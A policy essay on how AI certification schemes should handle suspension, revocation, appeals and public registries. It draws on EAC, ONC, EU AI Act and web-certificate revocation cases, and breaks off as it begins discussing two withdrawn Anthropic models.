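ONC's rule for terminations avoids much of this problem by treating existing and new customers differently. Hospitals that already use the software keep a certified product until the appeal is over, which protects their Medicare payments. New customers do not buy a product that ONC has decided to decertify. An AI scheme could use this rule for faults that are serious but not urgent, and keep dangerous systems suspended throughout the appeal.

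A fast appeal reduces the harm under either rule. ONC's hearing officer normally has 30 days to decide an appeal, whereas the EAC's manual sets no deadline. This is a serious omission because a system in the EAC's programme stays decertified until the appeal is decided.

The EAC's manual also gives two different deadlines for filing an appeal. One passage allows 20 business days (about four weeks) and another allows 20 calendar days, so an appeal filed on day 25 would meet only the first deadline. Manufacturers should assume the shorter deadline applies.

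### What the vendor has to prove, and to whom

An EAC appeal is hard to win. The people who decide it must defer to the original decision, and the manufacturer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that its system met every requirement. They can overturn the decision only if they find the disputed facts "highly probable". If the appeal fails even in part, the system stays decertified.

This does not fit the preponderance standard that the EAC uses for its initial decision. Suppose the EAC thinks a breach is 55% likely and decertifies the system. On appeal, the manufacturer points out a mistake in the laboratory's report, and the chance of a breach falls to 40%. The system now probably complies, but a 60% chance of compliance is not "highly probable", so the manufacturer loses.

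An AI scheme should choose one threshold for each kind of system and apply it both to the first decision and on appeal. If "highly probable" means 75%, the EAC's appeal standard is equivalent to decertifying a system whenever the chance of a breach exceeds 25%. That threshold is right if leaving a bad certificate in place is three times as harmful as wrongly revoking a good one, but in that case the EAC should have used it from the start. Appeals don't need a higher standard than the first decision, because deference to the investigators already accounts for the fact that they examined the machine and interviewed witnesses, while those who hear the appeal have only the record. Deference also discourages appeals that merely repeat the manufacturer's case.

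In an ONC appeal, the hearing officer reviews ONC's work rather than the product. The developer can argue that ONC applied its rules incorrectly or that the information ONC provided did not sufficiently support the decision. This is fairer for AI, because a vendor may be able to show that a test was badly designed long before it can prove that its model is safe. But a developer could win because ONC explained a correct decision badly. ONC can reduce that risk by clarifying its reasons in a written statement to the hearing officer.

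The hearing officer must have had no part in the original decision, have no conflict of interest, and have been trained in a recognised code of ethics. The officer normally decides on the written record, and can hold a hearing to clarify it but not to hear witnesses or accept new information. A developer must therefore include all its evidence in the appeal. This keeps the procedure short, but it would suit AI cases less well if the main dispute is about a test. The people deciding such an appeal should be able to order one more test from a laboratory that neither side has used, at least when the result would settle the matter.

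Both American programmes keep the appeal inside the agency that made the decision. ONC's hearing officer acts on behalf of the head of the office, and EAC appeals go to the agency's own commissioners or their designees. Article 44 leaves open whether a notified body can hear appeals against itself. A notified body that does so has a financial reason to rule either way, because the vendor is a paying customer and admitting an error could damage the body's reputation. At a minimum, the people who hear the appeal should not have worked on the case, and at least one should come from outside the body.

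Article 44 also does not limit appeals to vendors. It covers decisions of notified bodies "including on conformity certificates issued", which could allow a deployer or a person harmed by the system to challenge a decision to leave a certificate in force. Notified bodies should decide in advance whether to accept such appeals. If only vendors can appeal, a notified body that wants to avoid disputes will tend to be lenient.

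### When nobody can hear the appeal

In July 2026 the EAC lost all its remaining commissioners. According to Barrow (2026), in *Trump ousts election commission members in latest push to reshape U.S. voting*, President Trump fired the two Democrats, and the one remaining Republican resigned. The other Republican had left earlier in the year. The dismissals followed a Supreme Court ruling that the president can fire members of independent agencies without cause.

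When the Election Assistance Commission had no commissioners, its staff could still certify voting systems under the existing standards and decertify them. Just Security's *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?* explains that they could not process formal appeals against decertification. Since a system stays decertified during an appeal, a manufacturer whose system was decertified would have had no remedy within the agency.

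Outsiders could easily miss this problem because the EAC had maintained much of its core elections work, as Stella (2026) reported in October in *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency*. The risk was not new, since the EAC had previously spent several years without any commissioners.

The manual allows commissioners to designate other people to hear an appeal, but this doesn't help when there are no commissioners. A standing panel, appointed in advance for fixed terms, would be more reliable. AI schemes could also add a default rule. For example, if nobody can hear an appeal within 60 days, the revocation could become a suspension until somebody can. This would still protect the public from a dangerous system, and the vendor would not permanently lose its certificate without a hearing.

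Private certification bodies can fail in the same way. A small one might have only two people who understand a certain kind of model, both of whom worked on the original decision. It should arrange in advance for another body to supply reviewers.

### Private certification bodies and voluntary schemes

Private bodies issue most certificates under ONC's programme. They must be accredited to ISO/IEC 17065, an international standard for organisations that certify products, processes and services. They suspend and withdraw certificates using their own procedures under that standard. A private body can begin to withdraw a suspended certificate if the developer has not done what is needed to reinstate it. If ONC reviews the same matter, its conclusion overrides the private body's.

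Under ONC's rules, a developer has fewer rights when the private body withdraws a certificate than when ONC terminates it. ONC's appeal procedure covers its own suspensions and terminations, and the bans it imposes for a developer's conduct. It does not cover a withdrawal by a private body or the automatic ban that follows. The developer has to rely on whatever appeal the private body offers, although the consequences for its other products are the same. An AI law that attaches penalties to a private body's decision should also provide an appeal to somebody outside that body.

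Voluntary AI certificates, whether for a product or for a company's AI management under ISO/IEC 42001, rest on a contract between the vendor and the certification body. The contract therefore has to make the body's decisions enforceable. It should list the grounds for suspension or revocation, including false information and unreported changes, and state whether the certificate remains valid during an appeal. It should require the vendor to stop using the mark on the day of the decision.

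Vendors have more bargaining power in a voluntary scheme because they can threaten to take their business elsewhere. A vendor facing revocation might resign from the scheme first and tell its customers that it had chosen another certifier. The contract should let the certification body finish an open investigation and record the result even if the vendor leaves, because otherwise the worst cases may never reach a decision.

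### What authorities can do when there is no certificate

Most high-risk AI systems under the AI Act will have no certificate to revoke. For example, if a company has assessed its own program for ranking job applicants, there is no certificate to revoke when the program marks down people who have taken parental leave.

Article 79, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, requires the market surveillance authority to evaluate whether a system complies with the Act if it has sufficient reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system does not comply, the authority must require the company responsible to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be no more than 15 working days, or less if another EU product law requires it.

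A vendor that needs two months to retrain its model cannot meet that deadline, so it would have to withdraw or recall the program in the meantime. A vendor with a certified system might get longer, since Article 44 sets no maximum for a notified body's deadline. But the authority can also act against a certified system under Article 79, and must inform the notified body, which would then have good reason to review the certificate.

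If the company does not act in time, the authority must take provisional measures. It can ban or restrict the system on its national market, withdraw it or recall it. It then notifies the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere must ensure appropriate restrictions in their own markets. If one does, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide. For AI practices that the Act prohibits, these periods are 30 and 60 days. An unsafe system could therefore stay on sale in one country for months after another has banned it.

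Some vendors will have avoided the rules by classifying their system as not high-risk. Under Article 80, the authority can reject that classification and require the vendor to comply. It can also fine a vendor that misclassified the system deliberately.

The Commission's AI Office has exclusive authority over some systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same vendor and those built into very large online platforms. It can accept a company's commitments and make them binding, which ends the case without a finding of guilt, but it can reopen the case if the company breaks them or gave misleading information. It can also impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day that a company fails to comply. If the limit refers to daily turnover, a company with €5 billion in annual turnover would face a maximum penalty of about €685,000 a day.

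Procedural rights in AI Office cases are clearer than those in Article 44. Before it finds a breach, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering. The company has a right to see the file, apart from confidential and internal documents. A notified body could voluntarily adopt both safeguards for its own decisions.

### The route back to certification

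A vendor can usually recover a suspended certificate by showing that the reason for the suspension no longer applies. If an appeal against revocation succeeds, the EAC reinstates the voting system's certificate and treats the system as though it had been certified throughout. This protects counties that used the system in the meantime. AI schemes should copy the rule, because a wrongful revocation might otherwise leave a deployer uninsured for the months the appeal took.

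After a justified revocation, the vendor has to start again. The EAC treats a decertified voting system like any other uncertified system, so the manufacturer must submit a new application. A previously certified system that receives a new certification number normally also needs a new name or version number. The naming rule is sensible for AI too, since buyers could otherwise confuse a repaired model with the one that lost its certificate.

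ONC puts more emphasis on the people affected. After a termination or withdrawal, it lifts its ban only once the developer has put things right for them. A developer with an excellent new product would stay banned if hundreds of customers were still using the faulty one.

An AI scheme needs both conditions, and a third one if the vendor lied. In that case a good test result is not enough, because the certification body must again rely on information that only the vendor has. It could require an outside audit of how the vendor records and reports its tests, and check the system more often in the first year.

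The AI Act has no special procedure for restoring a withdrawn certificate, so the vendor has to apply for a new assessment. It can choose a different notified body. Since notified bodies must tell each other about the certificates they withdraw, the new body should ask for the earlier decision and test the repaired system against every finding in it.

This can leave a hospital or a border agency without a system it needs. Article 46 of the Act therefore lets a market surveillance authority temporarily authorise a specific high-risk system while the assessment is under way, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements, so a vendor cannot use the exception to keep selling a system it has not fixed. For AI in products such as medical devices, only the exceptions in the law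 on those products apply.

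## What a public registry should show

When a certification body revokes a certificate, the copy on the vendor's website doesn't change. A public registry, which lists certified systems and the current status of their certificates, lets buyers check whether a certificate is still valid. Existing registries vary widely in how much they show after a revocation.

The EAC removes a decertified voting system from its list of certified systems and notifies election officials. ONC's product list includes decertified health software and the developers ONC has banned. Australia's medical device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), publishes revocations of its own certificates in a database that has a "Grounds for revocation" field. IAF CertSearch, an international database of management system certificates, covers company-level certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001. A buyer can't learn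 from an entry there whether a particular product has passed a test.

### The EU database

Under Article 45 of the AI Act, which *Information Obligations of Notified Bodies* reproduces, a notified body must report every refusal, restriction, suspension or withdrawal of a certificate to its notifying authority and to the other notified bodies. The article sets no deadline for these reports and does not require notified bodies to send them to the market surveillance authority, which can act against the system itself. Notified bodies must also keep the information they obtain confidential.

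The public has to rely on a separate database, which Article 71 requires the European Commission to set up and maintain and for which the vendor enters the data. The table shows what the vendor must provide under the amended Annex VIII, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, and how much of that goes into the closed section for policing and migration.

| Information | Public section | Policing and migration section |
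|---|---|---|
| Vendor, trade name and identifying reference | Yes | Yes |
| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Data the system uses and how it works | Yes | No |
| Whether the system is on the market or in service, no longer so, or recalled | Yes | Yes |
| Certificate type, number and expiry date, and the notified body | Yes | No |
| Scanned copy of the certificate | Yes | No |
| Suspension or withdrawal of the certificate | No field | No field |

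The vendor must keep the entry "up to date", but the Act sets no deadline for updates, and a vendor that has just lost its certificate has little reason to hurry.

The entry has no field for a suspension or withdrawal, so even a prompt and honest update could not show that a certificate is no longer valid. If the vendor leaves the entry alone, a buyer sees a certificate that may have years left to run. If the vendor deletes the certificate's details, the vendor appears to have assessed its own system and never needed a certificate. The field for the system's status doesn't help either, since a system can stay in service after its certificate is suspended or withdrawn.

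The best solution would be to add a status field and have the notified body fill it in on the day of its decision. Until lawmakers do that, notified bodies could publish their own lists. Annex VIII has an optional field for a web link, and a notified body could require the vendor, as a condition of the certificate, to link to its list there. Buyers can also ask the notified body directly. They can identify it by the number that follows the CE marking, the EU's mark of conformity. This number must also appear in any advertisement that mentions the marking. The notified body's contract with the vendor should allow it to answer buyers, since its duty of confidentiality might otherwise prevent it from doing so.

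The database also leaves out many systems. It covers the uses listed in Annex III, including systems their vendors have judged not to be high-risk, but not AI in medical devices or the other products in Annex I. Vendors of systems for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, register them at national level instead.

Article 49(4) puts systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. The article leaves out the certificate's number, expiry date and scanned copy, so even those authorities will not find the certificate there. A market surveillance authority that issued the certificate itself will know its status from its own files, but an authority in another country will not learn it from the database.

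Some of this secrecy is justified, because an entry that names the face recognition system at a border crossing could help smugglers evade it. But that risk does not justify hiding how often such systems lose their certificates. The Commission could publish a yearly EU-wide count of certificates issued, suspended and withdrawn in these areas, without naming any system. The count matters because police and border agencies are among the main customers for biometric systems, the only systems in Annex III that may need a notified body.

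### Keeping old entries and giving reasons

Deleting revoked systems, as the EAC does, keeps a list simple, because everything on it is certified. But a buyer who can't find a product won't know whether it lost its certificate, never had one, or appears under another name. A deployer may also need the old entry to prove to an insurer that the system was certified on the day of an accident.

Deletion also hides how reliable certification is. If a certification body certifies 200 systems, revokes 14 certificates and deletes those entries, the registry shows 186 systems with clean records. Readers can't tell from it that 7% of the certificates were revoked. Lee and colleagues could estimate how often companies recall AI-enabled medical devices only because the FDA keeps records of both authorisations and recalls.

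Vendors can fairly object that a permanent entry would penalize them for a fault they repaired long ago. The certification body can largely answer this objection by linking the old entry to the new certificate. It could also limit how long entries stay in the registry. The AI Act requires a vendor to keep its declaration of conformity for ten years after it puts a system on the market, and a registry could keep entries for at least that long.

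A certificate's status can mislead readers if the registry doesn't give the reason for it. According to ASTP/ONC's *Certification Program Enforcement and Oversight* (2025), a guide from the US health software office under its former name, a private certification body must start suspending a certificate if the developer misses a repair deadline or fails to pay its fees. "Withdrawal" usually means that a developer has stopped supporting a feature and asked to remove it from the certificate, but it can also mean that a private body has revoked the certificate. A hospital that saw only the word "withdrawn" might worry about a routine change or ignore a serious fault.

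The registry should give the reason for a revocation as a category, such as "unpaid fees" or "safety fault", with a sentence or two of explanation that distinguishes a suspected fault from a confirmed one. It should leave out anything that would help an attacker exploit the fault. Vendors should be able to add a short reply, because they will worry that competitors will quote the entry against them. Notified bodies have a duty of confidentiality, so before issuing a certificate they should get the vendor's agreement to publish the reasons for any later revocation.

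### Showing cases that are still open

Many of the cases that certification bodies open end without action. In the earlier retesting example, about 26 of 200 compliant systems undergo a needless second test, and a registry that showed every open case would attach a warning to all 26. The EAC avoids this by keeping its investigations confidential.

Complete secrecy can also do harm, as a US government pilot called WISeR shows. The pilot uses AI vendors to help decide whether Medicare will approve certain treatments in advance, though it is not a certification scheme. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months, over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The agency did not announce the demands, and the public learned of them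 from records that a campaign group obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human review. Anyone considering one of these vendors for similar work would have wanted to know about these problems.

A reasonable compromise is to publish a case once the certification body has confirmed a critical finding or suspended the certificate. The remediation window opens at about the same time, and new buyers then have a strong reason to want to know about the fault. A registry entry also lets them check the vendor's account of it.

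### Identifying the version and allowing automatic checks

Annex VIII requires a system's trade name and "any additional unambiguous reference" that allows people to identify and trace it. A release number would satisfy this, but arguably so would a product code that stays the same across releases. A registry should require the exact release. For software that runs on the deployer's own computers, it should also publish the file hashes, as the EAC does for voting systems. A hosted model's entry should instead give the date on which the certification body last compared the model's answers with those recorded at certification, so that buyers can see how old the comparison is.

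Most deployers will not remember to check a registry after buying a system. A deployer that checks by hand every three months will learn of a revocation about 45 days late on average. A program that checks every day, much as a browser can check whether a website's certificate is still valid, reduces the average delay to half a day. When the status changes, the program should alert a named person rather than switch the system off by itself, because a hospital that loses its triage software without warning could harm more patients than the fault would.

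Article 71 provides for machine-readable information in the EU database, which should make it easy to write programs that check certificates. But the database has no field to show that a notified body has withdrawn a certificate, so a program would report a withdrawn certificate as valid if its expiry date had not passed. This could be worse than having no program, because staff who trust it will stop checking for themselves.

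### Telling deployers directly

After ONC terminates a certificate, the developer must notify all potentially affected customers of the faults and the termination "in a timely manner". The developer is well placed to do this because it knows who its customers are, but it also has an interest in delaying the message and making the problem sound minor. The EAC contacts election officials itself, which is easier because they are a known group, whereas a body that certifies an AI system often doesn't know who uses it.

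Public authorities that deploy a high-risk system from Annex III must usually register their use of it in the EU database and link to the vendor's entry. If the database also recorded changes to a certificate's status, the Commission could automatically message all of these authorities when one occurred. Private deployers, such as shopping centres and employers, do not have to register, so a certification body could require each vendor to give it or a trusted third party a customer list and keep that list up to date. If a vendor objects to sharing its list, the body could write the notice and require the vendor to forward it to customers within two days and prove delivery.

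The notice has to state what the decision means for the deployer. According to ASTP/ONC, health software stays certified during a suspension, so hospitals can keep using it in Medicare programmes that require certified software, but they cannot do so after a termination. A hospital that mistook a suspension for a termination might start an expensive replacement it doesn't need.

### One entry on three dates

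The following entry is for an invented face recognition system that hospitals use to let staff through locked doors. The certification body fills in every field.

| Field | 1 March 2028 | 4 June 2029 | 1 October 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | DoorMatch 4.2, with its file hashes | Same | Same |
| Permitted use | Staff entrances, adults only | Same, if the suspension ends | None |
| Status | Certified | Suspended | Revoked |
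| Valid until | 29 February 2032 | 29 February 2032, if reinstated | Ended 1 October 2029 |
| Reason | None | Confirmed safety fault: a disguise let strangers in on 46 of 50 attempts; the standard allows 2 | Fault not repaired: releases 4.3 and 4.4 failed retests, with 31 and 22 of 50 |
| Advice to deployers | Follow the conditions of use | Have a guard check everyone who enters | Replace the system; keep the guard until then |
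| Next date | First audit by 1 March 2029 | Decision by 2 September 2029 | Appeal by 31 October 2029 |
| History | Certified 1 March 2028 | Added: audit passed 20 February 2029; fault confirmed 21 May; suspended 4 June | Added: revocation proceedings began 27 August; revoked 1 October |

In March 2028, a hospital comparing products can see in the registry that release 4.2 is certified for staff entrances. It can also see that the certificate does not cover the visitor entrance or the newer release a salesperson may be offering.

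On 4 June 2029, a hospital about to buy the system learns from the entry that it should wait or look elsewhere. Hospitals that already use the system learn that they need to screen what goes into it. The entry describes the fault well enough to show how serious it is, but doesn't reveal what the disguise looks like. It also gives the date by which the certification body must decide what happens next. A buyer who had looked two weeks earlier, after the body confirmed the fault, would have seen a certified system with an open finding.

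By 1 October, a buyer can see that the vendor tried twice to repair the system and made progress, but that 22 of 50 break-in attempts still succeeded, far more than the standard allows. The history is also useful later. If a thief got into a hospital's drug store in April 2029, the hospital can use it to show its insurer that the system was certified at the time. A buyer considering the same vendor's next product in 2031 will know to ask how it resists disguises.

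An entry limited to the certificate fields of the EU database would have shown the same certificate number and expiry date on all three dates, unless the vendor had changed the entry. The certificate would have appeared valid for almost 29 months after it was revoked.

### A proposal for machine-readable authorisations

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes replacing the certificate with a digitally signed file that other organisations' computers can check. Each file would authorise the use of one system in one place for one purpose. It would state the version of the rules that applied, any conditions, the expiry date and whether it has been revoked. It would also contain a hash of the evidence behind the decision, so that any later change to the evidence could be detected.

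The proposal has four grounds for suspending or revoking an authorisation: a serious incident, inaccurate or incomplete evidence, a change beyond the approved scope, and new thresholds from a regulator. Each revocation would go into a transparency log, a public record designed to reveal any attempt to alter past entries. Insurers, hospitals and regulators would all get the same answer when they query the log.

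The log is the best part of the idea because it would stop a certification body from quietly deleting a revocation, or from claiming after an accident that it had acted sooner than it did. Authorising each deployment separately would also give buyers more precise information. For example, a registry could show that a triage tool is authorised for adults at one hospital but not for children at another. But this would take a lot of work, since a product with 500 customers would need 500 authorisations.

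The scoring system is weaker. A deployment gets five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment (whether it behaves as people intend), effects on third parties, human control, and how well auditors can examine it. It passes only if the lowest score reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 70, a system that scores 62 for control fails even if its other scores are above 85. This sensibly prevents high accuracy from making up for a missing off switch. But Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, so read literally, a more dangerous system would pass more easily. The scales for risk and effects on third parties would have to be reversed.

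Authorisations would also end automatically when a score falls below its threshold. For safety-critical uses, the threshold applies to the lower end of the score's confidence interval, the range that probably contains the true value. A smaller retest produces a wider interval, so an unchanged system could lose its authorisation because the laboratory ran too few trials. It would be safer for a low score to open a case, as with any other statistical alarm, rather than end the authorisation automatically.

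Hashes would not prevent most of the frauds that have affected older certification programmes, because a vendor that invents its test results before submitting them will still get a valid hash. The proposal also lets regulators, insurers and infrastructure operators revoke authorisations, but sets out no appeal procedure. An insurer that wants to avoid a large claim should not be able to revoke the authorisation on which the claim depends.

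Saparning describes a blueprint but reports no trial of it. A certification scheme could adopt the signed status file and the public log without the scores, and both would work with the registry entry above.

### When the certificate covers less

A registry can report only on what the certificate covers, and ONC has just narrowed what its certificate covers. The October 2026 rule known as HTI-5, which removes 14 certification criteria for health software, also ends the programme's "model card" requirements for AI. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic, these include who built and paid for it, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and its known risks. Developers have also had to apply risk management to these tools,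 and both requirements end on 28 December 2026.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that the work of producing them discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and anti-discrimination rules. Most public comments on this part of the proposal opposed it. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements unchanged. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers of model cards were the hospital staff who choose software and check its safety.

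They had the better argument, because a purchasing committee has time to read about training data even if a doctor seeing a patient does not. The finding that clinicians ignored the cards is a reason to move them out of the clinical software. ONC could have put them in its public product list, where one copy would serve every buyer. FDA device review is only a partial substitute because it doesn't cover many of these tools.

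Hospitals will now have to obtain the information themselves. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that commenters feared developers would charge extra for functions that certification no longer requires. ONC replied that customers probably pay for these functions already and may now be able to see what each one costs. In its own analysis, ONC assumes that developers will invest their savings in new technology rather than lower their prices, so hospitals are unlikely to get cheaper software in return for the extra work.

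The change also affects what a registry can show. Until 28 December, a developer that fails to provide information about its sepsis alert's training data is in breach and could eventually lose its certificate. After that date, the same omission is not a nonconformity, so it can't lead to a revocation, and the product keeps a clean record. Revocations might fall as a result, and an outsider could mistake the drop for an improvement in the software.

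A clean record will also rest on less evidence, because less testing will reveal fewer faults. Developers will no longer submit plans for testing their products in real use, and will report results only for certain criteria about how programs exchange data. The National Law Review notes that ONC has also replaced the testing and reporting for one safety criterion, on software design, with a statement from the developer.

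A registry can reduce confusion by listing the requirements that each certificate covers and the edition of the rules behind it. Otherwise, products from June 2026 and June 2027 will both be listed as "certified" even if they met different requirements. For AI, the entry should also name the important properties that nobody has tested. A hospital that reads "accuracy of sepsis alert: not assessed" knows to ask the vendor how accurate the alert is.

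Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update to the model. This is good advice for a large hospital group with its own AI committee, but a small rural hospital has less power to insist. A promise in a private contract also doesn't help the next buyer, who can't see it or learn that the vendor broke it. Hospitals could partly solve this by agreeing on a standard clause that lets them share the vendor's answers with each other.

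ONC may return to AI oversight in its next proposed rule, HTI-6, which could appear before the end of 2026. According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), it is unclear whether ONC will propose new transparency requirements.

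## How fast and how publicly to revoke

Once a certification body has decided to act, it can change the registry entry within minutes, give weeks of notice, warn only the deployers, or act at once and explain later. Fast, public action stops deployers from relying on a false assurance and may deter vendors from breaking the rules. But it can also disrupt services that depend on the system, ruin an innocent vendor if the body is mistaken, and alert attackers to a weakness that nobody has fixed. Vendors that fear publicity may also stop reporting their own faults.

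Too few AI certificates exist to test these arguments. The best-documented evidence comes from website security certificates, which issuers sometimes revoke thousands or even millions at a time.

### The deadlines for website certificates

A website's certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real site, such as a bank's, and not an impostor's. A certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the site's domain name. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the industry's rules, set two deadlines for revoking a certificate.

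| Deadline | Main grounds |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | Someone else has the site's secret key; the check on who controls the domain was unreliable; the owner asks for revocation |
| Five days | The certificate contains inaccurate information, or that information has changed materially; the owner misused the certificate or broke the contract; the authority broke the rules when issuing it |

On the web, a certificate authority must revoke a certificate within five days for false information or a material change. The rules allow neither a remediation window nor suspension. The authority chooses a date within the deadline by weighing how severe the problem is, how revocation would affect the site and its visitors, and who has complained. It must also investigate any report of a problem within 24 hours and send preliminary findings to both the site's owner and the person who reported it. An AI fault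 takes longer to reproduce, but a certification body could still promise both sides a first answer within a fixed number of days.

### Let's Encrypt misses a deadline

On 29 February 2020 the non-profit certificate authority Let's Encrypt found a bug in its software. Domain owners can publish a record of which authorities may issue certificates for their sites, and Let's Encrypt had not always rechecked this record before issuing a certificate. According to Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020), the bug may have affected about 3 million certificates, or 2.6% of those active. The vast majority posed no security risk, but the rules required Let's Encrypt to revoke them all by 5 March.

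When Let's Encrypt asked for an exemption, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, replied that it grants none and that each authority must decide whether revoking would do more harm than not revoking. According to *Let's Encrypt*, the incident report that jaas filed with Mozilla, the authority had revoked 56% of the certificates by the deadline. Owners had already replaced nearly all of those. The authority left about 1.34 million certificates in place, most of them still in use.

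The main worry was that visitors who met an error page would look up how to switch off the check. The top search result for one such error gave instructions. Few visitors would switch the check back on, and many would start to ignore other security warnings. AI certificates could have the same problem. A hospital that receives three suspension notices about trivial faults may not read the fourth, so a certification body should save its fastest procedure for serious faults.

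But this argument would excuse any authority whose mistake was large enough. Let's Encrypt acknowledged that the same reasoning would apply to future incidents of this size. It planned a way to warn websites' servers directly so they could replace their certificates automatically before the deadline.

In the meantime, it revoked the remaining certificates in stages. Twice a week it checked which sites had installed a replacement, then revoked their old certificates. By 4 May about 125,000 were left, compared with the 533,000 it had projected if it only let certificates expire. The last ones ended by 29 May. The industry's rules have since become stricter and now require certificates with this kind of fault to be revoked within 24 hours.

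### DigiCert's customers go to court

In July 2024 the certificate authority DigiCert found that it had left out an underscore in one of its checks on who controls a domain. The error affected 83,267 certificates, which the company had to revoke within 24 hours (Rowley, 2024, in *DigiCert*). At first it refused every request for a delay. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned of temporary disruption to websites and services (*DigiCert Certificate Revocations*, 2024).

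One customer, the health payments company Alegeus, went to court, and about 20 hours after DigiCert sent its notice, a judge temporarily barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. DigiCert had tried to grant extra time only in exceptional cases, but reviewing customers' reasons overwhelmed its staff. After the order, it extended the deadline to five days for all its customers and revoked the last of the web certificates on 3 August.

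Many customers did not see the warning in time, and some mistook the email for phishing. Most had not automated certificate replacement, and some of those who had automated it still could not finish within a day.

DigiCert's contract with Alegeus allowed DigiCert to revoke, but a court still issued a temporary restraining order. CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with TROs* (2025) explains that American courts consider whether the applicant would suffer irreparable harm, whether it is likely to win, how the hardship to each side compares, and what the public interest requires. Courts can issue such an order without hearing the other side. An AI certification body should therefore have evidence of the danger to the public ready before it sends a revocation notice.

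One commenter on DigiCert's report suggested revoking first and telling customers afterwards, which would have left nobody time to sue. This would have broken websites without warning. An AI system keeps running after its certificate is revoked, so the disruption might be smaller, but a deployer could lose its insurance cover overnight without knowing.

Certification bodies should decide in advance who may have more time. In a case reported on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, a certificate authority required every customer seeking a delay to explain what harm revocation would do to the community, why the customer could not replace the certificate within five days, and when it could. The authority did not accept holidays as a reason. The industry now requires each authority to have a plan for mass revocation, with measurable triggers, up-to-date contact details and an annual test. AI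 certification bodies will need such plans too, because many certified products may depend on one faulty model.

### Who notices a revocation

Even a fast revocation has little effect if nobody checks for it. Censys' *The DigiCert DCV Bug* counted 33,201 of DigiCert's affected certificates in use on the public web on 30 July. On 6 August, three days after DigiCert had revoked them all, servers were still using 26,373 of them, or 79%.

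Browsers can miss a revoked web certificate. According to *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025), most go ahead with a connection if the service that reports the certificate's status does not respond. Chrome also receives a daily list of revoked certificates, but according to Mozilla's *CRLite*, the list covers only about 1% of all revocations. Firefox now downloads a compressed list of all revocations and updates it every 12 hours. Mozilla considers full coverage essential because about half of revocations have no stated reason, so a browser cannot reliably pick out the dangerous ones.

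AI deployers have no equivalent of a web browser that checks certificates for them, so notifying them quickly can matter more than deciding quickly. Reaching a decision in five days instead of ten helps little if deployers check the registry only every three months.

### Whether fast revocation deters anyone

If a certificate authority repeatedly breaks the rules, browser makers can punish it by no longer trusting its certificates. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would do this to Entrust, one of the oldest authorities, after six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve (*Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, 2024). Many of these failures were late revocations, according to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024). Ristić's *Entrust in Trouble* (2024) traces the persistent problems back to 2020. Apple and Mozilla set cut-off dates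 for Entrust within three weeks of Chrome's, according to the website of DigiCert, an Entrust competitor.

Google limited the disruption by rejecting only certificates that Entrust issued after 11 November 2024. Websites could keep using older certificates until they expired, which took at most 398 days under the rules at the time. A notifying authority could treat an unreliable AI certification body the same way, but the body's existing four-year certificates would then stay valid for far too long without a reassessment.

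The penalty may have influenced DigiCert, which discovered its own error about a month after Google's announcement. It refused all delays at first and finished revoking the certificates within five days. But this is a single case, and it concerns a certifier. The website owners in these incidents had mostly done nothing wrong, so the incidents do not test whether fast revocation deters dishonest vendors.

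A vendor deciding whether to hide a change will consider how likely it is to be caught and how much it would lose. The speed of revocation affects only part of that loss. If certified sales earn the vendor €100,000 a month, a procedure that takes six months instead of one lets it earn another €500,000. The certification body could recover that money through contractual penalties without rushing the investigation. Making the penalty certain is therefore a better way to deter vendors than deciding within days.

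### AI systems are harder to replace

The comparison with websites fails most clearly when a revoked certificate has to be replaced. A site with a new certificate offers its visitors the same service as before, and software can make the change in minutes. A hospital that loses its triage system has to choose another product, connect it to patient records, test it and train its staff. The vendor can't get a new certificate until it has repaired the system and passed a retest.

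Website owners can also avoid some revocations by waiting, because their certificates expire soon. The maximum lifetime fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. The rules do not require authorities to revoke the shortest-lived certificates. By contrast, if a fault appears at a random point in the life of a four-year AI certificate, an average of two years remain. Shorter lifetimes would help, but nobody could fully reassess an AI system every 47 days. A certification body could instead make each certificate depend on passing a quick check every few months, such as comparing the system's answers with those recorded at certification.

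The grounds for revocation are also clearer on the web. An authority either performed the required check or did not, whereas a certification body may be only 60% or 70% confident that an AI system is in breach. A five-day deadline would force it to act on much weaker evidence. The web rule is most useful for AI when the breach is equally clear, such as when a file hash shows that a vendor has replaced the certified model.

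### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government forced two AI models offline with almost no notice. This was an export-control action, not the revocation of a safety certificate, but it is the best recent example of how the sudden loss of an AI system affects its users.

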